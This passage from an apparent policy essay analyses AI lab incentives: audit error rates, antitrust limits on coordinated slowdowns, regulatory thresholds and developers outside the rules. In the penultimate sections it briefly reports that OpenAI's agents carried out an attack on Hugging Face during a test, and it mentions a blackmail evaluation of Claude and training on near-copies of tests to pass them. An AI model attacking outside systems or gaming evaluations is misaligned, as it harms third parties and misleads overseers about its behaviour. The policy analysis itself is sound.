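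Audits could also change what labs gain from careful work, an effect Gan's model doesn't include. In the earlier lemons example, a $20 search raised an AI model's value to customers from $60 a month to $100, but they paid $80 for either kind because they couldn't tell the two apart. If a perfect audit identified the searched model, customers would pay $100 for it and $60 for the other. The careful lab would then keep $80 after paying for the search, $20 more than the careless lab.

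Real audits make mistakes. Suppose half the labs have done the search and all of those pass, but a share $e$ of the careless ones pass too. Customers will then pay $60 + 40/(1+e)$ dollars for a model that passed, and being careful is more profitable only if

$$\frac{40(1-e)}{1+e} > 20, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{1}{3}.$$

The auditors therefore have to catch at least two-thirds of the careless labs. If they catch fewer, a lab does better by skipping the search and hoping to pass.

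Auditors could probably reach that standard for failures that already have a good test. For failures nobody has anticipated, they would have to judge the quality of the search, which takes expertise and a lot of access. They would also have to publish their findings for customers to learn anything. thezvi suspects that an unwilling company could game legally required risk reports without much difficulty, and asks what would happen to a lab whose audit went badly.

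### Antitrust law and the incumbents

Labs could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to release models more slowly, but competition law makes that risky. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement between competitors to delay their products looks much like a cartel restricting supply, and good intentions may be no defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The court refused to accept the society's justification that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

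Labs can probably share test methods and safety research, as several already do, with much less legal risk than if they agreed to limit their speed. They can also obey a government order to wait, because that isn't a private agreement. Antitrust law therefore mostly hinders agreements on speed, which would help most, judging by Gan's model. This gives labs that want such a limit a reason to ask for legislation.

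Critics reply that big companies like regulation because it keeps out small ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that regulating labs with many lawyers lets those labs write the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei's plan relies on the regulator but doesn't explain how to keep it honest. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a related objection from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group and says conflicting state laws weigh most heavily on smaller businesses.

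The fixed costs are a fair concern. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. A threshold can exempt most small companies. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is about 300 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, far more than an ordinary start-up can afford. A newcomer would face the costs only as it approached the frontier, although that is also when it would start to threaten the leaders.

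Amodei has a commercial interest in making other companies follow practices that Anthropic has already adopted. But he also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company that mainly sought protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

### Developers outside the rules

A common rule removes the disadvantage only if it covers the companies customers would otherwise switch to. In the worked example, competition added $2.5 billion to the cost of waiting. If a share $x$ of that business would go to developers outside the rule, waiting costs the lab $0.5 + 2.5x$ billion dollars, which is less than the $1 billion that waiting is worth as long as $x$ is below 20%. So the rule can leave out some developers and still work, but the lab would again have a reason to hurry if a quarter of the lost customers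 could switch to a foreign or open-weight model.

Chinese developers are the main worry in the United States. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a three-month delay wouldn't erase the lead, but several might. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. The AI Futures Project's detailed plan starts with an international agreement, but the group accepts that regulating at home first may be better.

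Labs sometimes write exceptions into their own rules in case competitors don't follow similar ones. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that a lab work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is sensible for a lab acting alone, but one reckless company could release all the others from their promises. A law without such an exception would restrain labs more reliably, but it could let a rival it doesn't cover pull ahead.

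Some critics think even a law that covered every American release would regulate the wrong thing. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, objects to an earlier proposal by Amodei, arguing that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. Rules about release dates would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. But most ordinary failures of learned goals harm people only after release, so a national rule could prevent many of them without any agreement with China.

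### Tests that labs can study for

Any rule has to define what it covers and what counts as a pass, and labs can then optimise for that definition. OpenAI suggests setting its thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A Lawfare commentary similarly criticises bills whose definitions of AI may not fit future models.

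Tests of goal generalisation are especially easy to game, because a lab could pass a fixed test by training on near-copies of it. When Anthropic tried this with the blackmail test, Claude's wider behaviour improved little.

Regulators could make their tests harder to prepare for by keeping them secret and changing them often. They could also judge how a lab searched for failures instead of setting a pass mark, but labs would find it harder to know in advance what would be enough. An inspector who couldn't tell a good search from a bad one might also end up judging it by how many weeks it took.
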